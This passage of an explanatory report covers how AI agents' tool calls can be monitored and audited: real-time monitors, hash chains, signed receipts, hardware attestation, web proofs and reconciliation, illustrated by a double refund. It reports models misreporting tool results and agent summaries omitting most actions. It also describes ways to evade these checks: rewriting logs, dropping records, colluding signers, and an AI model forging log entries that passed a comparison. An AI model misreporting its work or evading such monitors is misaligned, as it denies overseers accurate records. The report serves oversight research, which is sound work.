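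The provider loses this advantage when the sandbox contacts an outside service. If the refund code ran in the provider's sandbox, the provider could record both payment requests and the timeout. It would then have as much information as the retailer's harness has in the original example, but still would not know whether the first request had moved money. The retailer would also have to give code in that sandbox access to its payment account, which many companies would be reluctant to do.

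Hosting also does not guarantee that a record exists. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer, which by their definition can be a model provider, may choose not to collect or store an agent's inputs to respect users' privacy. Some customers also have contracts that limit what the provider can keep. Where the provider does keep a record, an auditor may have to rely on the provider for evidence about the provider's own model. Hosting therefore helps the provider much more than it helps the auditor. It also covers only a small part of Anthropic's tool traffic.

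### Checking actions as they happen

A real-time monitor checks each event, such as a tool call, tool result or outgoing request, against a set of rules as it arrives, whereas an investigator can read a log months later. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring works best for clear violations, such as an agent using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive information or exceeding a usage cap. A monitor can also flag unusual patterns.

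For its refund agent, the retailer might use these rules:

- No single refund can exceed $100, and the day's refunds cannot exceed $5,000.
- The refund tool can contact only the payment service.
- More than 20 refunds in an hour triggers an alert.

When an event breaks a rule, the monitor can block it, alert someone or pause the agent until a person approves. Chan and colleagues compare the pause to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. They also suggest letting users request human review of any action a monitor takes against their agent. Pauses only help if they are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who see too many approval requests get used to clicking through them.

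A monitor does not need to keep the events it reads. Chan and colleagues give the example of a messaging app whose filter deletes harmful messages without anyone keeping a chat log. To apply the retailer's rules, the monitor needs to keep only a running total for the day and a count for the past hour. It can discard the customer's name, the order number and the conversation as soon as it has checked the refund. This makes monitoring acceptable to some customers who would refuse logging, but it also leaves little evidence if the rules missed something.

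These checks would miss the double refund if the monitor read only the model's proposals. The model proposed one refund of $80, which is under the limit, goes to the right service and adds one to an ordinary hourly count, so the monitor would be right to let it through. Even a very capable AI model monitoring the whole conversation would see only that the customer was owed $80 and the agent proposed refunding that amount.

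With execution data, the monitor could enforce a much better rule, that one tool call can lead to only one payment request unless a repeat uses the same idempotency key. When the retailer's code tried to send the second request, the monitor would find that call_A had already produced a request with key k1 and that the new key was k2. It would hold the second request while someone checked with the payment service, found that the first refund had gone through and cancelled the second. The monitor would need to store only the call's ID and the key, perhaps for a day.

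If the first request really had been lost, the rule would make the customer wait for the refund until someone checked. It would not delay a retry with the original key.

To stop the second payment, the monitor must also receive the request before the code sends it. A monitor that reads the log a few seconds later can only alert the retailer that it may have paid twice. The retailer can easily put a check in front of its own payment requests, but a model provider cannot, because the code sends the retry before the provider could learn of it. The provider could then warn the retailer or refuse the agent's later requests.

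One advantage a model provider has as a monitor is that it serves many integrators at once. Chan and colleagues describe problems that appear only when someone combines information from several agents, such as many agents moving money at the same time and overloading a market. Each company would find nothing unusual in its own records. A provider could notice the pattern from the proposed transactions alone, but it could not tell how many went ahead.

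Rules written in advance cannot cover everything, so some monitors use a second AI model to judge whether an action makes sense. Because this takes time and money, AgentSight runs its second model in the background, which suits alerts better than blocking. Anthropic says its published tests of whether models recognise consequential actions, and whether monitors catch the ones models miss, show "meaningful but incomplete coverage". It recommends combining several kinds of control.

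### Logs that reveal later changes

An auditor who reads the retailer's log after a complaint has to consider whether someone at the retailer edited it first. A *hash chain* makes such edits easier to detect. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text together with the previous entry's fingerprint:

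*fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)*

Here is a chain for the refund, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call_A: model proposes a refund of $80 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | First payment request timed out | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Second payment request succeeded | b940 | 25fd |

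Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "First payment request refused", which would make the retry look reasonable. The fingerprint of entry 2 would change to, say, 91a3, but entry 3 would still contain b940. Anyone who recalculated the chain would find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch.

The employee could quickly repair the chain by recalculating the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3. To make this detectable, the retailer must regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control. The rewritten log will end in a different fingerprint, so an auditor who already holds 25fd will know that something has changed. The auditor does not need to hold the log, so the retailer can keep its customers' details private until there is a dispute. The auditor cannot detect changes made before the retailer hands over a fingerprint.

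A chain protects only what its keeper wrote. If the retailer's software records "refused" at the moment of the timeout, the false entry gets a valid fingerprint and every later check will succeed. The checks will also succeed if the software never records the first request. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the retailer's code treats a timeout as a failure and might well log the first refund as "failed". To find the mistake, the auditor would need a record that the retailer did not write, such as a signed statement from the payment service that it paid $80 twice.

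## Signed and attested tool results

If the payment service signed a statement about each $80 refund, the retailer could not alter or forge these statements. An investigator looking into the double refund would then have evidence from the company that moved the money.

A *digital signature*, as used in Web Bot Auth, is a short code that only the holder of a private key can calculate from a message and that anyone with the public key can check. If someone changes $80 to $800 in the message, the check fails. Several proposals use signatures to create *receipts*, which are signed records of single tool calls.

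A valid signature does not make a message true, so a receipt is only as good as its signer's knowledge and honesty. An investigator might want evidence for any of four claims about the refund:

- **Request:** the model asked for an $80 refund.
- **Receipt by the service:** the payment service got the request.
- **Answer:** the payment service gave a particular answer, such as "succeeded".
- **Lasting effect:** the $80 left the retailer's account and did not come back.

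The model provider is well placed to sign the request, and some providers already sign something similar. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its API can recognise the reasoning when an integrator sends it back. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and also signs the parts of a response that contain tool calls. But these signatures do not let third parties verify the output, so an auditor with a copy of the retailer's conversation could not use them to confirm that the model had asked for one refund.

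### Receipts from the agent's own runtime

The harness, which many papers call the runtime, can sign a receipt whenever it runs a tool. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses such receipts to catch models that misreport what their tools returned:

1. The runtime runs the tool and records its name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts, such as the sender of an email.
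2. It adds a code calculated with a secret key that the model never receives.
3. The model reads the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It then writes its answer and labels each factual claim as, for example, a direct reading or an inference.
4. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the tool found three emails and the model reports five, the program flags the answer. It also flags any claim that cites a receipt that does not exist.

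Basu tested this on 1,800 invented agent responses in four languages, two-thirds of which contained a deliberate error. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and took about 12 milliseconds per response. It did best on invented tool calls (94.2%) and worst on invented web sources (78.4%). The six types of error were equally common, so the overall detection rate should equal the average of their six rates, but that average is 87%, not 91%. Basu cautions that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

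The code on these receipts is an *HMAC*, which uses the same secret key to create and check a code. That is enough for a company to catch its own model's mistakes. But if the retailer gave an auditor the key, the auditor could forge receipts too, so neither could prove to anyone else who had made a particular one. The formula for the code in Basu's paper leaves out the number of results and the key facts, so someone could change those fields without invalidating the code, although Basu says the signature protects the number of results.

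Other designs move the signing into a separate program. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a local service signs each receipt with a private key and rejects any action that would bypass it. Gupta reports that receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of events in 85% of test episodes. The paper's text gives a false alarm rate under 7%, but a table gives 9%. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy whose receipts record separately whether a tool ran and whether it succeeded. Its signing software has no function for signing the model's own prose, so the model's written claims cannot become signed evidence.

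A separate program makes forgery harder for a misbehaving agent, but the retailer still runs the program and can access the key. The retailer could sign a receipt for a refund that never happened, and an outsider with only the receipts could not tell. As with a hash chain, an honest mistake also passes every check. The runtime would sign a valid receipt for one $80 call that returned "ok", even if the call was a mistake.

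### Receipts from a gateway

An integrator can also put a gateway between the agent and its tools. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) proposes Acta, a receipt format for such gateways. Farley designed it mainly for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools.

When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the call against the retailer's rules and signs a receipt for its decision. The receipt records the tool and whether the gateway allowed, denied or rate-limited the call, or held it for human approval. It can also include a hash of the rules. If the retailer publishes them, an auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that a $100 refund limit applied.

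The hash has to match the rules in force at the time of the decision. *CATP* (2026), a similar design, copies it from the log entry the software made when it enforced the rule, rather than recalculating it from the current rules. If a retailer lowers its refund limit to $50 after a complaint, the receipt for the earlier refund still carries the hash of the old rules.

An auditor also has to get the gateway's public key from a trustworthy source. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false receipt with their own private key and include the matching public key, and the signature would pass. Farley therefore forbids checkers from relying on a key inside the receipt unless a trusted outside source confirms it.

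Farley warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance" and recommends a second receipt after the tool returns. For the refund, even the second receipt might record only "ok", because the timeout and the retry both happen inside the refund tool. A gateway that handled the retailer's outgoing payment requests could record both requests. However, Acta receipts omit raw arguments for privacy, so the amounts would appear at most as hashes.

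The integrator can still lie undetected, because it controls the gateway and its key. The gateway mainly protects the retailer from the retailer's own agent, which cannot sign a false approval if it has no access to the key.

Acta is also only a proposal. Farley's Internet-Draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version expires on 2 March 2027.

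### Receipts from the service that acted

The payment service received both refund requests and made both payments, so it can sign for facts that the retailer's software could not know. Some services can already issue receipts of this kind. *Signed Offers & Receipts* documents an optional extension to x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. With the extension, a service signs a receipt for each successful paid response. The receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and, if the service chooses, a transaction ID. It does not contain a hash of the returned data, so a buyer could prove that the service confirmed delivery but not what it delivered.

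The x402 receipt also travels in a response header, so it is lost if the connection breaks before the response arrives. If the payment service had used this method, the retailer would have received a receipt only for the second refund, though it most needed one for the first.

*Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, describes receipts, signed by one service, that an agent must show before another service will act. Each receipt contains hashes of the request and response, the time and a single-use number. For example, a payment service could refuse an $80 refund until the agent showed the warehouse's receipt for the returned item. If the agent requested a second refund with the same receipt, the payment service would refuse because the number had already been used. This rule would have stopped the double refund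 if the retailer's code had reused the warehouse receipt in its retry.

A service can also sign before it acts. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes receipts in which an organisation confirms that it has admitted a particular message under a particular policy. The checking software treats a receipt as evidence of admission only, not of completed work. It also does not treat a log entry as evidence that the message arrived. The software rejected all 17 faulty sets of evidence in one test, but the study used invented healthcare messages rather than real disputes.

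### How Sello works

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner can find the receipt there even if the original response never arrived.

A transparency log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the top hash, is left. As in a hash chain, altering any entry changes the top hash. To prove that the log contains a particular receipt, its operator only needs to supply the hashes along the path from that receipt to the top, about 17 for a log of 100,000 entries. Independent witnesses also sign the top hash, so the operator cannot quietly replace it.

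The payment service needs the owner's public key to encrypt the receipt. A compromised agent could supply the wrong key and leave the owner with unreadable receipts, so Sello puts the owner's key inside the access token that the agent already has to present. The issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot swap the key without invalidating the token. The token can also list the logs where the owner will look for receipts.

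When a request arrives, the service does the following:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the owner's key.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt and encrypts it with the owner's key.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt, together with a short unencrypted header, using its own private key.
5. It sends the result to a log, which returns a proof that the entry is there.

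For the first refund, the encrypted part might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | An ID derived from the token |
| Action | The type of call, such as a tool call |
| Input | A hash of the request for $80 |
| Output | A hash of the payment service's answer |
| Result | "Success" (the alternatives are "error" and "denied") |
| Time | 14:02:08 |

The service can add its own fields, such as the ID of the model's tool call. The header identifies the service's signing key, the log and the token (by its hash). Anyone can read the header, so it reveals a little about the agent's activity.

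To find its receipts, the retailer calculates the hash of the token and asks each log for matching entries. For each entry, its software then does the following:

1. It checks that the header names the log that returned the entry.
2. It checks the proof that the log contains the entry.
3. It looks up the service's public key in a registry and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the receipt with the owner's private key.

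If any step fails, the software rejects the entry. The retailer in the example would find two valid receipts about ten seconds apart, both marked "success", and would know that the timed-out request had gone through. To confirm that each was for $80, the retailer would need to compare its own copies of the requests with the hashes, unless the payment service had put the amount in an extra field.

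The retailer could also check the log before retrying. If it found a receipt for the first request, it would know not to send another. Without a receipt, it still wouldn't know whether to retry, both because of the limit that Li proved and because the service might not have published the receipt yet.

Sello sends its receipts to the agent's owner, which in this example is the retailer whose code caused the double refund. The model provider could not read the receipts and would learn about the second payment only if the retailer chose to share them. An auditor would also depend on the retailer, although Figuera suggests an extension that would encrypt each receipt for a regulator as well.

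An auditor who receives only the decrypted text of a receipt also can't verify it, because the payment service signed the encrypted version. The retailer would have to decrypt the receipt in the auditor's presence or reveal enough about the encryption for the auditor to repeat the decryption.

### Stolen keys, false receipts and repeats

Suppose a thief steals the payment service's signing key on Monday and the service revokes it on Wednesday. On Thursday, the thief signs a false receipt and backdates it to the previous week. If the retailer relied on the date inside the receipt, it would accept the forgery because that date is before the revocation.

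Sello instead uses the time when the log added the entry. The thief can write any date in the receipt but cannot make the log record an earlier time, so the retailer rejects anything the log added after noon on Wednesday. Genuine receipts from before the theft remain valid, which matters to an auditor who may examine them years later.

This rule does not catch a forgery that the thief publishes on Tuesday. The registry could move the revocation time back to Monday, but the retailer would then also reject the genuine receipts from those two days. Owners can also learn of a revocation up to 24 hours late, because they may use a stored copy of the registry for that long. The registry is also a weak point, since whoever runs it decides which key belongs to the payment service. Figuera describes the current version, a signed file, as a stopgap.

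Sello assumes that the agent and the company running it may be dishonest but that the service is honest, so the service is the party that can lie undetected. If the service paid twice through its own error, it could sign a receipt for only one of the payments, and the owner might never notice. It could also collude with the company running the agent and sign a receipt for an action that never took place.

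To counter collusion, Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services that took part in the same task, because a false story is harder to maintain if all of them have to support it. This works better for a trip that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank than for the retailer's refund. The warehouse could confirm that the customer returned one item, but only the payment service could confirm how much money it sent.

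A service could also sign the same event again to make it look as though the agent had acted twice. Figuera proposes that owners treat receipts as a single event if they match in signing key, token, action, input, output and time to the second. This deals with exact copies, but a dishonest service could get around it by changing the time.

The rule could also hide a real duplicate. If the retailer's code sent the same request twice within a second, and the payment service answered "succeeded" both times, the owner's software would merge the two receipts into one. The receipts in the example would stay separate because they are about ten seconds apart. If each answer included a unique refund number, the output hashes would differ and the software would keep both receipts.

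Sello's cryptography adds very little computing. Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Verifying 100,000 in a batch would take roughly 32 seconds, which is slightly longer per receipt. The timings come from a laptop with a simulated log and no network delay, so they don't include how long a receipt would take to appear in a public log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and publish the receipt in the background. Each signed receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request, because it contains hashes rather than the data. Figuera reported that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026.

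### Two signatures on one record

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a receipt that two parties can sign. They are the agent that ran the tool and the *caller* that delegated the work to it. The service that received the request does not have to take part, which makes XAIP easier to introduce than Sello but leaves out the party that knows the most about the effect.

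Suppose the retailer's support agent hands the refund to a sub-agent that another company runs. After the tool finishes, the sub-agent's software writes a receipt containing hashes of the task and the result, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and the type of any failure. It signs the receipt and sends the text to the retailer's software for a second signature. Before signing, the retailer's software should check that it delegated the task and that the task hash matches what it sent. It can decline to sign, in which case the receipt carries only the sub-agent's signature.

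If the sub-agent's code made the mistaken retry, the record would show a successful call that took 11 seconds and returned "ok". Both companies could sign the record in good faith, but neither signature would reveal the second payment.

The caller's signature is good evidence that it delegated the task but weaker evidence about the result, because the caller may not have checked the result or even received it. The company that runs the sub-agent could therefore misstate the outcome without the caller noticing, and the two companies together could invent the whole call. If the retailer runs both agents, it holds both keys, so the second signature adds almost nothing. xkumakichi acknowledges all of this and notes that co-signing neither prevents collusion nor makes a record true.

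Signatures from both ends of the call would be stronger. Figuera describes Signet, an open-source project in which the tool's server also signs its own response. XAIP is another individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and its current version expires on 3 January 2027.

### Hardware proof that particular code ran

The weakness of receipts from a runtime or gateway is that the integrator can change the software that writes them. *Remote attestation* makes such a change detectable. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read or alter. The process usually works like this:

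1. As software loads into the protected area, the processor calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. An auditor sends a random number and asks for a report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the number, using a key that the auditor can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

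*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof that a program is running as expected, even though the person checking cannot inspect the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, the manufacturer and an up-to-date list of approved measurements.

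If the retailer ran its refund code this way, an auditor could be confident that nobody had swapped in a different version. But the measurement would match even though the code was faulty. Attestation would help find the mistake only if the auditor also read the code and noticed that it made a new idempotency key for each retry.

Attesting the logging software would be more useful. Suppose the retailer ran a published harness that recorded every payment request and sent the records to the model provider. With attestation, the provider could be fairly sure that the retailer had not edited the harness to hide retries. But the retailer could still run other software on an ordinary machine with the same payment credentials, and the attested harness would not record what that software did.

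Attestation has become practical for agents in the cloud, but giving each agent its own protected virtual machine slows start-up and limits how many agents a server can run. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured start-up time of about 18 seconds for each machine and cites a limit of around 500 machines per server with AMD's technology. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 agents, the slowest 1% of scheduling delays exceeded 38 seconds, more than 22 times the equivalent with ordinary containers.

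Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, runs many agents in one protected machine and uses the processor's privilege levels to separate them. It saves time by reusing measurements of the parts that stay the same and attesting only what has changed. It also protects the graphics processor that runs the model, and it keeps a log that reveals later edits. They report that Omega performs as well as unprotected systems and much better than giving each agent its own protected machine.

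Omega's guarantees don't cover what outside services do. It could produce strong evidence that an agent sent two payment requests, but not that the payment service acted on them. Bodea and colleagues also assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude physical attacks and *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. These exclusions matter when the retailer has physical access to its own machines and a reason to tamper with them.

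The standards for attestation are further along than those for agent receipts. The IETF published a general attestation architecture in 2023 and a token format, which is a proposed standard, in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines records of agents' actions with the 2023 architecture.

### Proof of what a web server sent

The payment service's website or API can provide evidence even if the service never signs a receipt. But the retailer cannot prove what it received just by saving a copy, because both ends of an ordinary encrypted web connection share the keys that protect the messages. The retailer could use those keys to forge a convincing reply.

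A *web proof* prevents this by splitting the secret material for the retailer's side of the connection between the retailer and a third party, called a notary, so that neither can complete the connection alone. The retailer can read the messages, but the notary cannot. At the end, the notary signs a fingerprint of the whole exchange. The retailer can then show an auditor selected parts, such as the amount and status of a refund, while hiding its password and the customer's name. The server needs no new software because its side of the connection is ordinary.

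An alternative that uses fewer resources is a proxy that runs in a trusted execution environment, passes messages between the agent and the server, and attests to what it relayed. The proxy handles the messages unencrypted, so a hardware flaw could expose passwords.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured both methods on calls to AI models, using a tool called TLSNotary for the web proofs. These are the average times per message for four of the models:

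| Model | Direct call | Hardware proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The proxy added about 1% to 20% to the time of a direct call. A web proof added 15% to 80% for the first message, and by the 32nd it took roughly two to seven times as long as a direct call. The overhead grew because each message to a model includes the whole conversation so far, and TLSNotary takes longer when there is more data. A refund request is short and does not grow, so its overhead should be closer to that of a first message.

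Notaries also limit the size of each exchange. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested accepted 4 KB sent and 16 KB received, while their own notary handled 64 KB in each direction. These limits are ample for a refund but too small for many documents.

One trading agent used the proxy for public market data and web proofs for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matter for occasional trades, but a customer waiting in a support chat might notice them.

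For the refund, a web proof of the second request would show that the payment service returned "succeeded". The first request never got a reply, so there would be none to prove. But the retailer could later look up the order on the payment service's website through a notary, and the resulting proof would show both $80 refunds.

The notary could help the retailer lie by signing a false transcript. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing its role between several organisations or running it in protected hardware, which added about 12% to the total time in their test. They also assume that the server is honest, so a proof of a false web page would still be valid. Their system also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent. The retailer could present a lookup from before the second payment, so an auditor should insist on an answer that includes the server's own date.

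### Testing the evidence on the refund

These are the claims that each design could support if its signatures were valid:

| Design | Request | Receipt by the service | Answer | Lasting effect | Who could lie undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime receipt (Basu) | On the integrator's word | Only by implication, if an answer came back | On the integrator's word | No | The integrator |
| Gateway receipt (Farley) | On the integrator's word | No | Only with a second receipt, on the integrator's word | No | The integrator |
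| Service receipt (Figuera) | That a request used the agent's token, not that the model proposed it | Yes | Yes, as a hash | No | The service |
| Agent and caller (xkumakichi) | That the caller delegated the task | No | Mainly on the agent's word | No | The agent's operator about the result; both signers about the whole call |
| Attested harness (Bodea and colleagues) | What the approved code recorded | No | What the approved code recorded | No | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |
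| Web proof (Grigor and colleagues) | Yes, if it covers the model provider's reply | Yes, if the server replied | Yes | Only as of a later lookup | The server, or the notary and integrator together |

A receipt from the payment service cannot show what the model proposed, because the harness may have changed or repeated the call. A web proof of the model provider's reply could show the original call. An auditor could compare that proof with two Sello receipts and conclude that the model proposed one refund but the payment service made two.

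The receipts cannot show that an effect lasted, because their signers write them at about the time of the call. If the customer has closed their card account, for example, a refund may come back to the retailer days after the payment service signed that it had succeeded. The retailer might also notice the mistake and recover one of the payments. Someone has to check the order again later to detect such changes. The payment service would have to sign the result of that check too, or the retailer would have to obtain it through a notary.

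## Finding missing or false records by comparing sources

Suppose an auditor asks for every receipt for the support agent's refunds in one month and gets ten, all with valid signatures. The agent could still have issued twenty refunds. The auditor cannot establish *completeness*, meaning that no relevant record is missing, from the ten receipts alone, because they contain no trace of the other ten. Figuera uses the same numbers to explain why a set of genuine receipts may be incomplete.

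A hash chain cannot show that its newest entries are missing, because the shorter chain is still valid. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, deliberately produced this failure in a test system that recorded each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Shaw set the system's database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven confirmed decisions disappeared, and every chain still passed verification.

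*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general limit. An agent that sends only the emails in its log can produce the same log as one that also sends an unauthorised email and leaves it out. An auditor who has only the log therefore cannot tell which happened, even if the log is signed. The auditor needs a record from someone outside the integrator's control who would have seen the extra email.

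### How records go missing

The simplest way for an agent to leave no receipts is to use services that do not issue them. If an owner finds no receipts, the agent may have been idle or may have used such services.

The integrator can also delete records or lose them by accident. *Nexus* (2026) examines crashes that happen after an outside service has acted but before the agent's software has recorded the action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found a less obvious cause of missing records in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, although nothing in those records looked wrong.

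A receipt that reaches a transparency log can still be missing from the owner's search results. The log's operator may withhold it, or the search index may not cover the right field. Figuera warns that Rekor, the public log Sello uses, may need extra software before owners can search it by token. The owner may also search a different log from the one where the service published the receipt.

### Making gaps visible

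Sequence numbers can reveal missing records. If the payment service numbers the agent's refunds and the auditor gets receipts 1 to 6 and 8 to 10, the auditor can tell that number 7 is missing. But receipts 1 to 8 would look complete even if there had been ten refunds, unless the auditor can ask the service for the latest number. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating agents, keeps a separate count for each monitored channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. Actions on unmonitored channels aren't numbered, so the counts can't reveal that records of them are missing.

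In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated lost records and used the gaps in the numbering to calculate a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. The range contained the true number in 94% of trials when the log lost records one by one, but in only 0.2% of trials when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

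Software can also learn which events usually follow each other and raise an alert when one seems to be missing. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that this method detected 92.3% of omissions. Most of the omissions it missed involved retries and fallbacks that the software had not previously processed, so it might well miss a problem like the double refund.

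To avoid losing records by accident, an integrator can save a record before it lets an action go ahead. Shaw's system did this when its database was set to save entries before confirming them. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault over 155,946 requests and found no decision that reached the client without a record. But 287 requests left a record even though the client never got an answer, so an auditor could not assume that every recorded action had happened.

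For receipts that a transparency log holds but leaves out of a search, Figuera suggests three remedies:

- **A signed complete answer.** The log's operator signs a statement that its results include every matching entry up to a certain point in the log. The operator can still lie, but if an omitted receipt from before that point turns up, the owner can prove that the statement was false.
- **A full scan.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it without the operator's help. The owner can also recalculate the top hash to confirm that the download is complete. This is expensive for a large log. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, 100 million receipts would take up about 47 GB, and nearly all of them would concern other people's agents.
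- **Several independent logs.** The service publishes each receipt in more than one log, and the owner searches all of them. All the operators would then have to collude to hide a receipt.

None of these remedies helps if the service never published a receipt. For that case, Figuera sketches *heartbeats*, messages that chosen services would send every few seconds whether or not the agent had called them. If the heartbeats stopped during a session, the owner would know that something had interrupted the records. The company running the agent could block the heartbeats too, so Figuera suggests also sending some directly to the owner. Even then, an agent could use a service outside the chosen group without interrupting any heartbeats.

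Heartbeats can also reveal that a monitor has stopped working. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has monitors report that they are running and recommends treating silence as an incident, for example by restricting the affected agents until monitoring resumes. This only works if someone notices the silence. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes a monitoring program that stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it. A program can also keep sending heartbeats while failing at its job. In another incident from the study, an agent accidentally switched on a heartbeat mode and answered every user with the standard heartbeat reply. The system removed these replies before they reached anyone, so users received no answers for 13 hours.

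### Reconciling the records of the refund

*Reconciliation* means matching records from different sources and explaining the differences. Here are the four records of the double refund, assuming that the payment service includes the amount and idempotency key in its receipts:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model provider's copy of the conversation | call_A for $80; result "ok" |
| Retailer's harness log | call_A; request with key k1 timed out; request with key k2 succeeded |
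| Payment service's receipts | k1: $80, succeeded at 14:02:08; k2: $80, succeeded at 14:02:18 |
| Payment service's current state | $160 refunded on the order |

The agent's own summary would add little. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions.

If someone has permission to see all four records, they can reconcile them as follows:

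1. Choose a period and wait long enough for late receipts to arrive.
2. Use the call ID to link each tool call to its payment requests, and the idempotency key to link each request to its receipt. If an ID is missing, use the order, amount and time.
3. Check the links in both directions. Starting from the tool calls reveals refunds that the agent proposed but the payment service never made. Starting from the receipts reveals payments that the agent never proposed.
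4. Compare the total with the payment service's current state.
5. Classify every item, including those that remain unexplained.

*Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026), an Internet-Draft, compares a database's own activity counts with the receipts from a gateway in front of it. It classifies each item as matched, present only in the database's counts, present only in the receipts, excluded by a stated rule, or undecided. If a count goes down during the period being compared, the whole comparison fails because someone may have reset the count.

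Only some of the possible comparisons expose the extra $80:

| Comparison | Result | Does it expose the extra payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's copy and the tool call in the harness log | One call and one "ok" in each | No |
| Provider's copy and the harness's payment requests | One call, two requests | No, but it gives a reason to check |
| Harness log and receipts | One recorded success, two payments | Yes |
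| Provider's copy and receipts | One call for $80, two payments of $80 | Yes, if something links the receipts to the call |
| Provider's copy and current state | $80 proposed, $160 refunded | Yes, if nobody else refunded the order |

The receipt that does not fit the harness log is for the first payment, which the retailer's code recorded as a timeout.

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison on coding agents. A separate program logged the messages between each harness and its model, along with the processes the agent started. The researchers then removed, changed or invented one entry in each of 66 harness records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test, a harness wrote 28 false records and protected them with a hash chain. The comparison detected all 28, although the chain passed verification every time.

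The model provider can supply the second record in such a comparison. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the separate log exactly. The integrator cannot alter these copies, so they are good evidence of what the model proposed and what text it received. But if the harness gives the model false information, the provider's copy contains it too. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed, only the process log revealed the false report, because it held the test program's exit code.

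Payments also need a strict rule that one record can account for only one payment. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to add false entries that their comparison would miss. The model succeeded all 35 times it copied a genuine entry, because the comparison could match both copies to the same outside entry. A stricter version that used each outside entry only once caught all 50 attempts in the next round, though it flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. Dogru's looser rule allows a single receipt that names a table to account for any number of queries to it, because one database request can legitimately cause several queries. If an auditor applied that rule to refunds, one receipt for the order could account for both payments.

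Checking the current state can find duplicates even when each record looks right. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a customer should have earned 155 loyalty points from a $15.50 purchase. The agent called the right tools in the right order and correctly told the customer how many points the purchase earned. But a repeated checkout had doubled the balance to 310, and only a check of the final balance revealed the error.

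### Innocent mismatches

Many differences between records have ordinary explanations:

| Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call, two payment requests | The code retried with the same idempotency key | Whether the payment service made only one payment |
| One tool call, two payments | The retailer split the refund between a card and a gift card | Whether the payments add up to $80 |
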